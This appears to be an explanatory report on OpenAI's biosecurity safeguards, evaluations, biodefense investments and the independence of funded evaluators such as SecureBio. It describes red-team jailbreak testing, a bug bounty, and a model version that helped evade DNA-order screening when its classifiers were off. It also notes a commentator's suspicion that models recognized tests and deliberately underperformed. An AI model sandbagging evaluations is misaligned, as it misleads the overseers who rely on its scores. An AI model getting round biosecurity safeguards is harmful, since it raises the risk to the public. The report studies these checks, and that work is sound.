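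The seven attacks that OpenAI fixed are hard to interpret because they show both that the testing was useful and acted on, and that skilled testers kept finding ways in. The published results do not include a final round in which the testers tried and failed.

OpenAI also used the red teamers to test its enforcement. It ran two days of their conversations through the normal review process, which referred every active red teamer to human reviewers, and the reviewers banned them all. This is encouraging, but an attacker who spread requests over months and several accounts would be harder to spot than a tester trying hard for two days.

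#### A quiz for novices

OpenAI also ran a controlled test with people who had studied science or engineering, but not biology. Each participant took two 60-minute quizzes, one with only ordinary search engines and the other with both search engines and ChatGPT agent. The questions were about producing anthrax or the plant toxin abrin.

| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with ChatGPT agent |
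|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, which it defined using Cohen's d:

d = (average with the model − average without it) / standard deviation of the scores

OpenAI set its threshold for a large effect at d = 0.6, where the average person with the model would do better than about 73% of people without it. The published figures imply an effect of about 0.26 for abrin and almost zero for anthrax. OpenAI's statistical tests support its conclusion that the effect was not large.

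A smaller benefit remains possible. If the groups are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points worse with the model to 15 points better for abrin, and from about 13 points worse to 11 points better for anthrax.

The quiz also can't show whether the underlying model belonged at High, because the participants used a version with safeguards. A low score could mean that the model couldn't help much or that the safeguards had blocked it from helping. As a test of the safeguards, the quiz's main weakness is that participants had only an hour. OpenAI cited the result as evidence that people would not gain much by asking for dangerous information a little at a time, but it expected a real attacker to do this for weeks or months.

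#### The bug bounty

After launch, OpenAI offered a bounty to selected researchers for finding a single jailbreak that would work on a whole series of biological questions. Such a bounty can reach people the company would not have hired, and it continues after release, when real attackers are also looking for jailbreaks.

OpenAI repeated the idea with later models. According to NeuronFeed, it launched a Bio Bug Bounty with cash rewards for GPT-5.5 on the day it published that model's system card.

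### How did people respond?

Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, Teran said in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* that other companies should copy OpenAI's approach. Teran particularly praised the decision to act without definitive evidence, the detailed system card and the use of outside testers. The endorsement is of OpenAI's method rather than its results, because Teran relied on the company's description of the safeguards and left open how well they would resist jailbreaks. Teran also asked how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access and how quickly it could detect an attacker.

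AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* was more critical, though it rated the work about as good as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's and better than all other AI companies'. It noted that OpenAI was for the first time calling a model safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. This raised the standard of evidence the company had to meet.

Its main criticism was that OpenAI had not explained how test results translated into risk, or which results would have worried the company. The table above shows that the model scored below the median expert on one test and above most experts on another, but not how much either result counted. OpenAI went a little further with GPT-5 three weeks later. For a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, it gave 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as an "indicative threshold". It still did not explain how it would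 combine that result with the others.

AI Lab Watch also argued that OpenAI had never ruled out High capability in o3, which had outscored most expert virologists. Nolan quoted Barak's public defense of the decision, in which he wrote that in 2024 models may have offered only what people could find through search, but that this was "definitely not true today". That explains why OpenAI was worried in 2025, but not why ChatGPT agent needed High safeguards in July when o3 had not needed them in April.

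A third criticism was that OpenAI did not clearly state that it met its own security standard for High models. The Preparedness Framework requires these models to have strong protection against theft, since a thief could remove the other safeguards. OpenAI listed its general security methods, such as access controls and monitoring. AI Lab Watch added that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly check a claim to have met it.

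It was also skeptical about banning users, because they could open new accounts. OpenAI had anticipated this and described measures to catch people who return or use several accounts, but it did not publish a test of how well these measures work.

AI Lab Watch and OpenAI disagreed partly about which dangers deserve the most attention. AI Lab Watch considered misuse by customers relatively easy to solve and worried more about stolen models and misalignment. On that view, better biological safeguards are worthwhile but don't address the largest risks. OpenAI does not appear to have replied directly to the critique.

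News coverage showed another drawback of classifying a model as highly capable without proof. Fortune reported in its headline that ChatGPT agent could aid bioweapon development. OpenAI had said it could not confirm this ability, a caveat Fortune included only in the article itself. If the public mistakes every precaution for a finding, a later warning with better evidence may have less effect.

### Is the classification still a precaution?

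OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in August 2025, but for a somewhat different reason. It mainly wanted to prepare the organization for future updates that might be more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again reports no definitive evidence that the model had reached High and describes it as still on the cusp.

The test results explain the change of emphasis. SecureBio found GPT-5 about as capable as o3 in biology. On its Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5 scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42%, while human experts averaged 22.6%. By these measures, OpenAI now had High safeguards on a model that was no better at biology than o3, which it had released without the High classification. This strengthens AI Lab Watch's point about o3. But keeping the safeguards also made practical sense, because removing them for one model and restoring them for the next would have risked mistakes.

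With the safeguards on, GPT-5 refused every request in SecureBio's tests of longer and more practical tasks. OpenAI had also changed the model's training so that it could give a useful general answer without dangerous detail, rather than only answering fully or refusing. This approach is better suited to biology, where the same question may come from a student or an attacker.

OpenAI was still using cautious language in 2026, when it wrote that it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology. Its wording was firmer by November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's determination that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold, with no mention of precaution.

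Test scores had risen considerably by then. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with o3's 42% in 2025. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had scored about three points lower than GPT-6.2 Astra. These scores are an example of OpenAI's third premise, since the latest improvement was small but the total improvement since o3 was large.

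Higher test scores still do not prove that novices can do more in a laboratory. Although the classification is no longer called a precaution, it still requires a judgment about what those scores mean for people doing lab work.

#### The next threshold

OpenAI has begun to focus on whether its models are approaching Critical capability. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests of High and Critical capability in biology.

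Turner describes several of the newer tests. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it must invent methods for computational biology, and graders score how well each method works and how original it is. OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would suggest new threats in response to simple, open-ended prompts. The experts concluded it was weak at combining known ideas into creative or novel ones.

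OpenAI acknowledged that it had not yet decided what result from Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory project would be concerning. AI Lab Watch had criticized the 2025 tests for much the same gap. OpenAI now admits the gap for a particular test, so readers at least know not to treat the result as a pass.

Mowshowitz doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not certain. The models did slightly worse than their predecessor on the High tests and made a little progress on the Critical ones. Mowshowitz suggested that the models might have recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed. If they had, the scores would understate the danger, and small gains would be even harder to detect than in the invented example.

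#### Do the safeguards still work?

The safeguards have needed repairs as the models have changed. In October 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the external biological classifiers turned off, to see whether the model's own training would stop it from helping someone evade DNA order screening. The model refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier models tested the same way, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them.

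The classifiers blocked every request when they were on, so the public version would not have had this weakness. But a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted users. In either case, the model's training would be the remaining barrier. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. The corrected model refused every request in the test, 11 days before OpenAI released it to the public.

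## What followed from the 2025 biodefense summit?

OpenAI hosted a biodefense summit in July 2025, the month it released ChatGPT agent. It does not appear to have published a list of attendees, an agreement or any proceedings, so outsiders can't tell what the meeting changed. By October 2026, OpenAI had taken some action on four ideas it raised when it announced the summit: access to stronger models for vetted institutions, support for biosecurity startups, screening of DNA orders, and early detection of outbreaks. Most of OpenAI's help has been access to its own models, and no partner appears to have published evidence that this access has improved anyone's defenses.

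### The summit

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was inviting "a select group of government researchers and NGOs" to discuss dual-use risks, share progress and explore how its models could speed up research. The company also wanted to form closer partnerships with the US and allied governments, and to better understand how AI could help develop countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and other products that protect people from a biological threat).

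The only outside account of the summit seems to be one sentence in Teran's post on ChatGPT agent. Teran wrote that government researchers and nonprofits explored biodefense uses of OpenAI's models, with "some exploration" of ways to reduce dual-use risks. This suggests the meeting focused more on how the models could help defenders than on how they could help attackers, but one sentence is weak evidence. Teran did not name any participants or report any decisions. OpenAI's May 2026 summary of its biosecurity work listed several partners but did not mention the summit.

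The later steps may have had little to do with the summit. OpenAI was already developing rules for vetted access in June and had promised to be "actively involved" in helping biosecurity startups. It made no such promise about DNA screening or early detection, which it said companies and governments should work on together.

### Two investments

The first investment became public on 24 October 2025, when Valthos, a nine-person company in New York, launched publicly. Its founders are Kathleen McMahon, who had led the life sciences business of the software company Palantir, and Tess van Stekelenburg of the investment firm Lux Capital. Valthos raised $30 million from investors including the OpenAI Startup Fund, Lux Capital and Founders Fund, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed its share.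 Some news coverage, including a timeline in the Miami Herald, wrongly credits OpenAI with the whole sum. The timeline makes the same mistake with the $15 million round that followed.

In November 2025, OpenAI led a funding round for Red Queen Bio, alongside Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures. Red Queen Bio came out of Helix Nano, which was developing mRNA medicines and had helped OpenAI create tests of biological risk. Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a board member, Nicole Seligman, had invested in Helix Nano and would receive shares in the new company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had an indirect stake worth less than $2,500.

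OpenAI said none of the three took part in approving the deal. Its chief compliance officer and board members without a conflict of interest made the decision. This was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI compared Red Queen Bio with other startups or simply backed one it already knew.

Red Queen Bio now designs antibodies, proteins that attach to a virus and can stop it from infecting cells. The company generates candidates with AI models and grows cells to produce them, and scientists measure how tightly each one binds to its target. The results go back into the models for the next round. When an antibody binds more tightly, each patient needs less of it, so the same factory can protect more people.

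Red Queen Bio had raised $36 million in total by September 2026, according to *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026). It is starting with antibodies against bird flu and other influenza viruses, and hopes to move on to coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox. It plans its first clinical trials for 2027, so nobody yet knows whether its antibodies protect people. The company says it never makes or isolates dangerous pathogens.

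### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's main step on vetted access was GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that it introduced in April 2026. At first, only business customers in the United States could apply for access. They had to show that their research was legitimate and had a clear public benefit, that they had controls against misuse, and that they could limit access to approved users.

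The first customers OpenAI named included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, so GPT-Rosalind began as a product for the life sciences industry rather than a biodefense program. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) also describes a test with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on unpublished RNA sequences. GPT-Rosalind ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence would do, and around the 84th at writing new ones. These scores are for the best of ten attempts, and a scientist using the model would have to test the ten answers to know which was best.

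The second version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, came out in June. OpenAI rated it High in biology and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company relies mainly on vetting customers and does not use the automated monitors that block dangerous answers from its flagship models in real time. Customers must also guard against misuse by their own staff. OpenAI looks for suspicious activity after the model has been used and can restrict or withdraw access.

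This makes the model more useful to legitimate researchers. It also means that if a dishonest employee gets past the vetting and the model's training, OpenAI may learn of the misuse only after the employee has the answer.

OpenAI has since widened access. In September it opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organizations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October. Later that month, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic labs. This is limited to US universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The newest model in the series is GPT-Rosalind-6, covered in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026).

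### Rosalind Biodefense

On 29 May 2026 OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which pays for defenders to use GPT-Rosalind. Universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated groups, mission-driven companies and other qualified research teams in any country can apply if their project has a clear public benefit. Suitable projects include modeling how a disease spreads, detecting outbreaks, screening DNA orders, and working on measures other than drugs and vaccines.

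OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers successful applicants sponsored access and "launch support". It does not mention cash grants or state the value of the access. OpenAI also opened a separate route for selected US agencies and allied governments working on public health or biodefense. It had briefed the White House and several federal agencies beforehand, according to the Miami Herald.

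OpenAI described what four of the first partners were doing or planned to do.

| Partner | Its own work | Use of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Eon Biosecurity | Screens DNA orders according to what a sequence does | Planned to test GPT-Rosalind for analyzing sequences and writing threat assessments |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Designs countermeasures using AI, supercomputer simulations and laboratory tests | Examining how AI could help interpret data, pick better candidates, and connect simulations with experiments |
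| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Runs a protein-engineering platform | Intended to add GPT-Rosalind to the platform, to screen mutant enzymes faster for treatments, countermeasures and research on new threats |
| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | Works to speed up vaccine development, including for the Ebola outbreak of 2026 | Was getting access, with no specific project described |

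The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* named a fifth partner, SecureDNA, which also uses the model for DNA screening.

Nearly everything in the table is a plan. Fourth Eon was excited to start testing, and Livermore's program director said only that the work "may help" strengthen biodefense. Six months later, none of the five partners appears to have published a result from using GPT-Rosalind.

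### DNA screening and early detection

Laboratories can order custom DNA online, and many suppliers check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. A customer could try to avoid this check with a new sequence that works like a dangerous one but looks different. Fourth Eon therefore tries to work out what a sequence would do, as well as whether it matches a known threat.

In June 2026, OpenAI also publicly called for screening in an open letter to the US Congress, signed with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FoxxeLabs' *AI Giants Unite on Biosecurity*. The companies warned that AI was reducing the expertise needed to misuse synthetic DNA. Signing the letter required little of the companies, but a legal requirement to screen would reach suppliers that do not screen voluntarily.

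OpenAI's own models show why better screening is needed. SecureBio tested whether AI agents could get past commercial suppliers' screening algorithms. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. The public versions refuse these requests, but other developers may eventually release equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's clearest step on early detection was its investment in Valthos. The company is building a warning system that combines biological data from air, wastewater and other sources, according to GMX's *OpenAI invests in new AI startup to prevent terrorist bio-attacks* (2025). Such a system is useful if it finds outbreaks earlier than doctors and health agencies do, without raising too many false alarms. Valthos does not appear to have published figures on how early its system detects outbreaks or how often it raises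 false alarms.

### The June 2026 action plan

On 4 June 2026 OpenAI brought these efforts together in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*. The plan has five actions.

| Action | What OpenAI promises | Closest thing to a target |
|---|---|---|
| Equip defenders | Wider access for governments, national laboratories, universities, companies and nonprofits | None |
| Speed up countermeasures | Support for research on vaccines, drugs and other protection | Expert partners should be able to check the results |
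| Build early warning systems | Support for teams that look for unusual biological signals | Partners help decide where AI improves speed, accuracy or coordination |
| Strengthen diagnostics, preparedness and response | Help with tests, planning, protective equipment and cleaner air | Exercises should measure whether readiness improves |
| Measure impact and risk | Evaluations, pilot projects and shared benchmarks | OpenAI will measure real-world effects, but has not said which |

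None of the five actions has a numerical target, a budget or a deadline. OpenAI wrote that its work should be judged by outcomes such as earlier warnings and more effective countermeasures, but it did not say how early or how effective. CEPI's 100 Days Mission shows that targets are possible in this field, since it aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of the discovery of a new pandemic threat. OpenAI could at least have promised to report how many defenders have access and how many of their projects lead to a tool that someone uses.

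Much of the plan also depends on governments, which OpenAI asks to fund testing, expand manufacturing, and turn successful pilots into lasting programs. If they don't, OpenAI could do everything it promised and still see little improvement.

The plan's one firm limit on approved uses is that partners may not use the models for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or easier to spread.

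### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

OpenAI put a figure on its biodefense support in October 2026, when the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will work with government health and defense agencies. The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) sets out the funding:

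| Source | Amount | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, model access and technical support |

Google DeepMind plans to join research projects, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide its own AI models for biology.

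The headline figure of up to £300 million overstates what the lab can spend because the companies' share is not cash, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. Unless the lab finds other donors, as the government hopes it will, the money for scientists, equipment and materials has to come from the public £100 million.

Stan also noted that the government had not named a director, site or start date, or said how many years its £100 million is meant to cover. It is too early to expect results.

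### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

OpenAI's case for all this is similar to its argument for equipping cyber defenders first. In the action plan, OpenAI wrote that societies need AI to strengthen their preparedness faster than it increases the risk. OpenAI has not published evidence that this goal is being met.

The argument is stronger in biology because the same defenses also work against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. A better flu antibody would be valuable even if no terrorist ever used AI to make a weapon.

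But biological defenses take much longer to deploy than a software patch. OpenAI itself notes that a new drug in the United States takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from the discovery of a biological target to approval, and it designed GPT-Rosalind mainly to speed up the early stages. If a project takes T years, and AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, the new total is:

T × (1 − f + f / s)

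Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and early research accounts for a quarter of that time. If AI makes that research ten times faster, the total falls to 12 × (0.75 + 0.025) = 9.3 years. Regulators can move faster in an emergency, but companies still have to test the drug on people and manufacture it.

An attacker also has to do physical work, and most of the novices in the Active Site trial failed at it even with AI. But an attacker does not need clinical trials, a regulator's approval or millions of doses. Olivia Scharfman of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told The Wall Street Journal that attackers can take as long as they want, while defenders do not have years to design a countermeasure. This is a good reason to prepare before an attack, as Red Queen Bio is trying to do, and a reason to doubt that equally good models would leave the two sides evenly matched.

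A model might help a scientist spot an unusual outbreak, but defenders also need institutions that can investigate it, warn hospitals and pay for a response. CGSR, a security research center at Lawrence Livermore, reported after a workshop that the United States had stood down several biosecurity institutions, including the central coordinating function at the White House (CGSR, 2026).

According to the same workshop report, there is no good explanation for the near absence of biological attacks, since the technical barriers seem low. Attackers may prefer other weapons, or a strong taboo may hold them back. If so, the spread of expertise might add less risk than OpenAI fears. However, CGSR also stressed that adversaries' intentions are poorly understood, so counting on their restraint would be unwise.

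SecureBio has independently measured how well OpenAI's models can help someone evade DNA screening, but nobody appears to have published a similar measurement of how much GPT-Rosalind improves the screening. Fourth Eon or SecureDNA could provide one by reporting how many disguised dangerous orders its system catches with and without the model, and how many harmless orders it blocks by mistake.

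## Can groups that take OpenAI's money judge its models?

SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that measured how well OpenAI's models can evade DNA screening, gets money from both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. The company has paid for a test of one of its models, and in August 2026 SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the Foundation for a separate project, an early warning system for outbreaks. SecureBio published criticism of OpenAI's models both while waiting for the grant and after winning it. This is good evidence that the funding did not stop SecureBio from criticizing OpenAI, but it can't rule out that SecureBio softened its criticism slightly without being asked. Apart from any funding, every outside tester, including the government ones, needs OpenAI's cooperation to examine a model before release.

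### The AI Resilience program

The SecureBio grant came from AI Resilience, the OpenAI Foundation's program for reducing AI's risks. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, runs the program, which covers biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In March 2026 the Foundation pledged to give away $1 billion within a year, according to Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Three months later, Zaremba announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants.

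In biology, the Foundation prioritizes "pathogen-agnostic" defenses, such as cleaner indoor air, which work against both known and new diseases. Zaremba's reason is that AI could help people create a wide range of threats, so preparing for a short list of them would not be enough. The program also aims to make dangerous materials and equipment harder to get, detect outbreaks sooner, and improve protective equipment and medical countermeasures.

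In cybersecurity, Zaremba expects to focus on organizations that can't afford strong defenses, much as OpenAI does with Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. The Foundation also plans to fund research in formal methods, which Daybreak does not. These are mathematical techniques for proving that a program does what its designers specified. The Foundation's job listing, *Program Director, Formal Methods*, is for someone to build a portfolio of grants and contracts in the field. If the specification is right, a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, whereas fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none are left.

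The OpenAI Foundation has published little about who is getting the money. On 1 October, its home page still listed the June announcement as the latest news on AI Resilience. SecureBio's grant appears to be the only one in biology or cybersecurity with a named recipient and a stated amount. If it was part of the $130 million, it makes up about 13% of that sum.

### What the grant pays for

SecureBio plans to cut the time between collecting a sample and having a usable result from fourteen days to three.

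Most virus tests look for a particular virus. A PCR test uses short pieces of DNA that match a sequence the designers picked in advance, so it can't find a virus that nobody thought to look for. Metagenomic sequencing doesn't need a target. Technicians extract the genetic material from wastewater or nasal swabs and run it through a machine that reads huge numbers of short fragments. Software then compares the fragments with known genomes. A fragment that starts like a known virus and continues like something else could be a sign that someone engineered it.

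Speed matters because outbreaks can grow exponentially. Suppose the number of infected people doubles every four days. Waiting 11 more days for a result lets the outbreak grow by a factor of:

2^(11/4) ≈ 6.7

SecureBio expects most of the savings to come from better organization rather than new science. It plans to move samples to the laboratory faster, automate their preparation and process the data on many computers at once.

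It also plans to read an average of 80 billion fragments a week, because a new virus would contribute only a tiny share of the genetic material in a sample. If one fragment in a billion came from the virus, 80 billion fragments would include about 80 from it. A tenth of that volume would include about eight, which would be easier to miss or mistake for contamination. The laboratory can already handle more than 80 samples a week, but it has run well below that because the supplies are expensive. The grant therefore partly pays for using equipment and staff SecureBio already has.

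SecureBio will also start collecting nasal swabs in three more cities, check whether its methods miss any class of virus, and pay consultants to look for ways an attacker could avoid detection. The work should take a year, and SecureBio hopes it will show funders that fast detection is possible. A system that could protect a whole country would cost far more.

The grant is large for this kind of work. Open Philanthropy, an earlier funder, gave $3.43 million to SecureBio's sequencing program and $570,000 to an early warning project led by Jeff Kaufman. The Foundation's grant is more than four times those two grants combined.

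### How could the money affect SecureBio's judgment?

Kaufman now leads SecureBio's detection division, which receives the grant. A separate AI division tests models from OpenAI and other developers. In *Thoughts on Taking OpenAI Foundation Funding* (August 2026), Kaufman raised the worry that the AI division might go easy on OpenAI to improve the detection division's chances of getting more money.

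Kaufman believes the Foundation makes its own decisions. But its wealth depends on its stake in the company, and the two have almost identical boards, so the people responsible for the grants also have reason to care about a damaging report on the company's models.

The grant also came about through a contact at OpenAI. In May 2025 Kaufman spoke with Yo Shavit, who worked on national security policy at the company. When Kaufman shared notes from the call, colleagues mainly replied that OpenAI could start by not making models that help attackers. Shavit later introduced SecureBio to Zaremba. Shavit and Zaremba then both moved from the company to the Foundation.

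SecureBio could have managed without this grant. In a reply to a reader, Kaufman estimated that refusing money linked to OpenAI would have delayed the work by about six months. Refusing all money linked to AI companies, including donations from Anthropic's employees, would have been much harder, and SecureBio would probably have had to shrink the project or do something less valuable. The donations from Anthropic's employees matter because SecureBio evaluates Anthropic's models too.

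The length of the grant adds to the pressure, because SecureBio will need more money after a year and the Foundation is an obvious place to ask. A multi-year grant would have reduced this pressure, but SecureBio did not request one.

SecureBio has several protections against these pressures. Some are specific to the grant, and others come from its published rules for assessing AI models, which build on a standard it helped write with other evaluators.

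| Protection | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The two divisions have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables | Detection staff do not review the AI division's reports before publication | The divisions share a name and a reputation, and the AI division's leaders knew about the grant |
| The grant can pay only for detection work, from a separate account | The AI division gets none of the money | SecureBio as a whole still benefits |
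| The grant does not limit what anyone at SecureBio can research, publish or say | The Foundation has no formal power to block criticism | The Foundation can decline to give another grant |
| SecureBio refuses any payment that depends on its results | OpenAI can't pay more for a favorable report | OpenAI can hire a different evaluator next time |
| Developers see reports early and can point out confidential business information, but can't remove unfavorable findings | Readers should still learn about problems | Readers can't check for themselves what SecureBio removed |

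SecureBio also has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it discloses relevant ties. Other evaluators have adopted similar policies, such as Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

SecureBio has a closer financial tie to OpenAI than the grant. Developers typically pay for SecureBio's evaluations of their models, and OpenAI covered the costs of the one on GPT-5.5. Kaufman pointed out that this money goes to the people doing the testing, so no separation between divisions protects them from the incentive it creates. SecureBio refuses payment for some assessments and promises in its rules to disclose the funding, or lack of it, in every public report. The web version of its GPT-5.5 report does not appear to mention who paid, although Kaufman disclosed it four months later.

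These protections work best against open pressure, such as a funder asking SecureBio to drop a finding. Kaufman promised to make any such attempt public and to resign if necessary. But Kaufman was more worried that evaluators would slowly become more generous without anyone asking them to, and asked readers to speak up if they noticed it. Readers would find it hard to notice because they see only the finished report.

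### The GPT-5.5 assessment

Kaufman's best evidence of independence is SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. SecureBio's AI division published its criticism even though the organization had been working on the grant application for months and had received very positive signals, but no decision.

Kaufman said its biggest concern was that GPT-5.5 would appear to refuse a dangerous request and then provide closely related information that served much the same purpose. Kaufman called the safeguards "illusory" on the tests where this happened.

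The full report that SecureBio published was mixed, and its criticism was milder than Kaufman's short account suggests. Three experts spent about 22 hours talking with the model and found its refusals relatively robust. The model consistently recognized high-risk requests and usually gave only general answers, although some still contained information that could be misused. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained "a critical biosecurity consideration".

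OpenAI had also switched off its biological content filters for the assessment, so the results show how the model behaved when only its training restrained it. SecureBio warned that it could not tell how accurately the public version would refuse requests. SecureBio had access for one week and did not systematically test jailbreaks.

The assessment shows that a pending grant did not stop SecureBio from publishing an unwelcome finding, but not whether the report would have been harsher without the grant. Kaufman also chose the example. Even an evaluator that had begun to favor OpenAI might publish such a finding, because its reputation depends on catching problems that others may catch too.

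A rough calculation shows how much one case should change a skeptic's mind. Suppose a fully independent evaluator would publish a finding like this 90% of the time, and one that had started to soften its reports would do so 60% of the time. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the reasoning. By Bayes' rule:

new odds of independence = old odds × (0.90 / 0.60) = old odds × 1.5

Someone who started out 50% confident that SecureBio was independent would be 60% confident after reading the report. The report would be much stronger evidence if a compromised evaluator would almost never publish such a finding. It is therefore better evidence against outright suppression than against gradual drift.

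In a second case, SecureBio already had the grant when it reported the weak refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. That finding was less awkward for OpenAI than the one on GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had fixed the problem before release.

Comparisons between evaluators would be more informative than either case. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card has separate sections on biology tests by SecureBio and CAISI. If SecureBio's conclusions were milder than CAISI's on one model, the difference could come from the tests they used, but OpenAI's money would be a more likely explanation if the pattern repeated across many models.

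Such comparisons would also have to account for the developer's help. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities, but that SecureBio kept control of its methods. Because a developer knows its own model well, its advice can make a test harsher as well as gentler.

### Could outside defenses make developers less careful?

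Even if SecureBio's evaluators stay independent, the grant might also increase risk because AI companies may put less effort into their own safeguards if they believe the world is better protected against pandemics. Kaufman thought this effect was real but small, because the system would detect an attack earlier without coming close to preventing all the harm, and it covers only one of several ways someone could cause a biological disaster. Kaufman expected companies' investment in safeguards to depend far more on reputational damage, legal liability and moral pressure.

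Kaufman also noted that if improving defenses did more harm than good by making developers complacent, people worried about pandemics should make the world visibly more dangerous to frighten others into acting, which Kaufman considered a terrible idea.

The size of the grant matters less than how strongly developers react to it. Let p be the chance of a biological attack and h the harm it would do. Early warning reduces the harm by a fraction y, and weaker safeguards raise the chance of an attack by a fraction x. The expected harm is then:

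p(1 + x) × h(1 − y)

This is lower than the original p × h only if x < y / (1 − y). For example, if early warning reduced the harm by 10%, developers would cancel the benefit if they weakened safeguards enough to make an attack about 11% more likely.

Better outbreak detection may change little at OpenAI, because a model's rating under the Preparedness Framework depends on what the model can do, and better detection does not lower it. But OpenAI's leaders also have to judge how much remaining risk to accept, and a belief that outside defenses are strong could influence that judgment.

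Kaufman worried most that OpenAI could cite the grant as proof that it is dealing with biological risk, even though the Foundation made the grant, and so escape pressure to take more expensive steps. Kaufman asked people not to accept this excuse, to keep pressing OpenAI and its competitors to slow down, and to support regulation. Kaufman also doubted that the grant was good publicity, since many people dismiss engineered pandemics as science fiction, and thought that paying for children to visit museums would do more for OpenAI's image.

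A reader of the post objected that Kaufman was relying on forces that had already failed to restrain OpenAI, citing its handling of the Hugging Face breach. Kaufman agreed that OpenAI had been reckless and that reputation, law and morality would have to become much stronger to keep it from very dangerous work. But Kaufman argued that the grant would make almost no difference, because commercial competition was already pushing OpenAI to move as fast as it could.

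This reply addresses the worry about weaker safeguards better than the original post did, because it does not depend on OpenAI responding well to pressure. It addresses the worry about political cover less well, because if public pressure is already too weak, losing a little more of it could be harmful.

It is also unclear what refusing the grant would have achieved. Kaufman thinks OpenAI and its competitors would have kept improving their models, while SecureBio's warning system would have arrived later. The strongest reason to refuse is that a well-known biosecurity group turning down $17.2 million might have put pressure on OpenAI. Whether that would have been worth a six-month delay depends on how much attention the refusal would have drawn.

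### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's grant

The question of independence also applies to groups that comment on OpenAI without testing its models. On 17 August 2026 the company, not the Foundation, announced a grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the nonprofit for which Teran had written about ChatGPT agent. The grant was one of 14 chosen from more than 400 applications. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the projects share $1 million in funding, an average of about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in API credits. Nine concern the economy and public services, and five concern society's resilience.

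The Nuclear Threat Initiative will study how countries can share information about AI models' biological capabilities, the risks, and ways to reduce them. It will first examine whether such sharing would be legal, since rules differ between countries, and then design a basic system for it. Hayley Severance, who helps lead the group's biological program, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* that information also needs to move between laboratories. The project will last six months, and OpenAI expects results in 2027.

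OpenAI has not disclosed the nonprofit's share of the money. According to OpenAI's announcement, the 14 projects together could get up to $1 million in credits, but Scientific American reported that each recipient could get that much.

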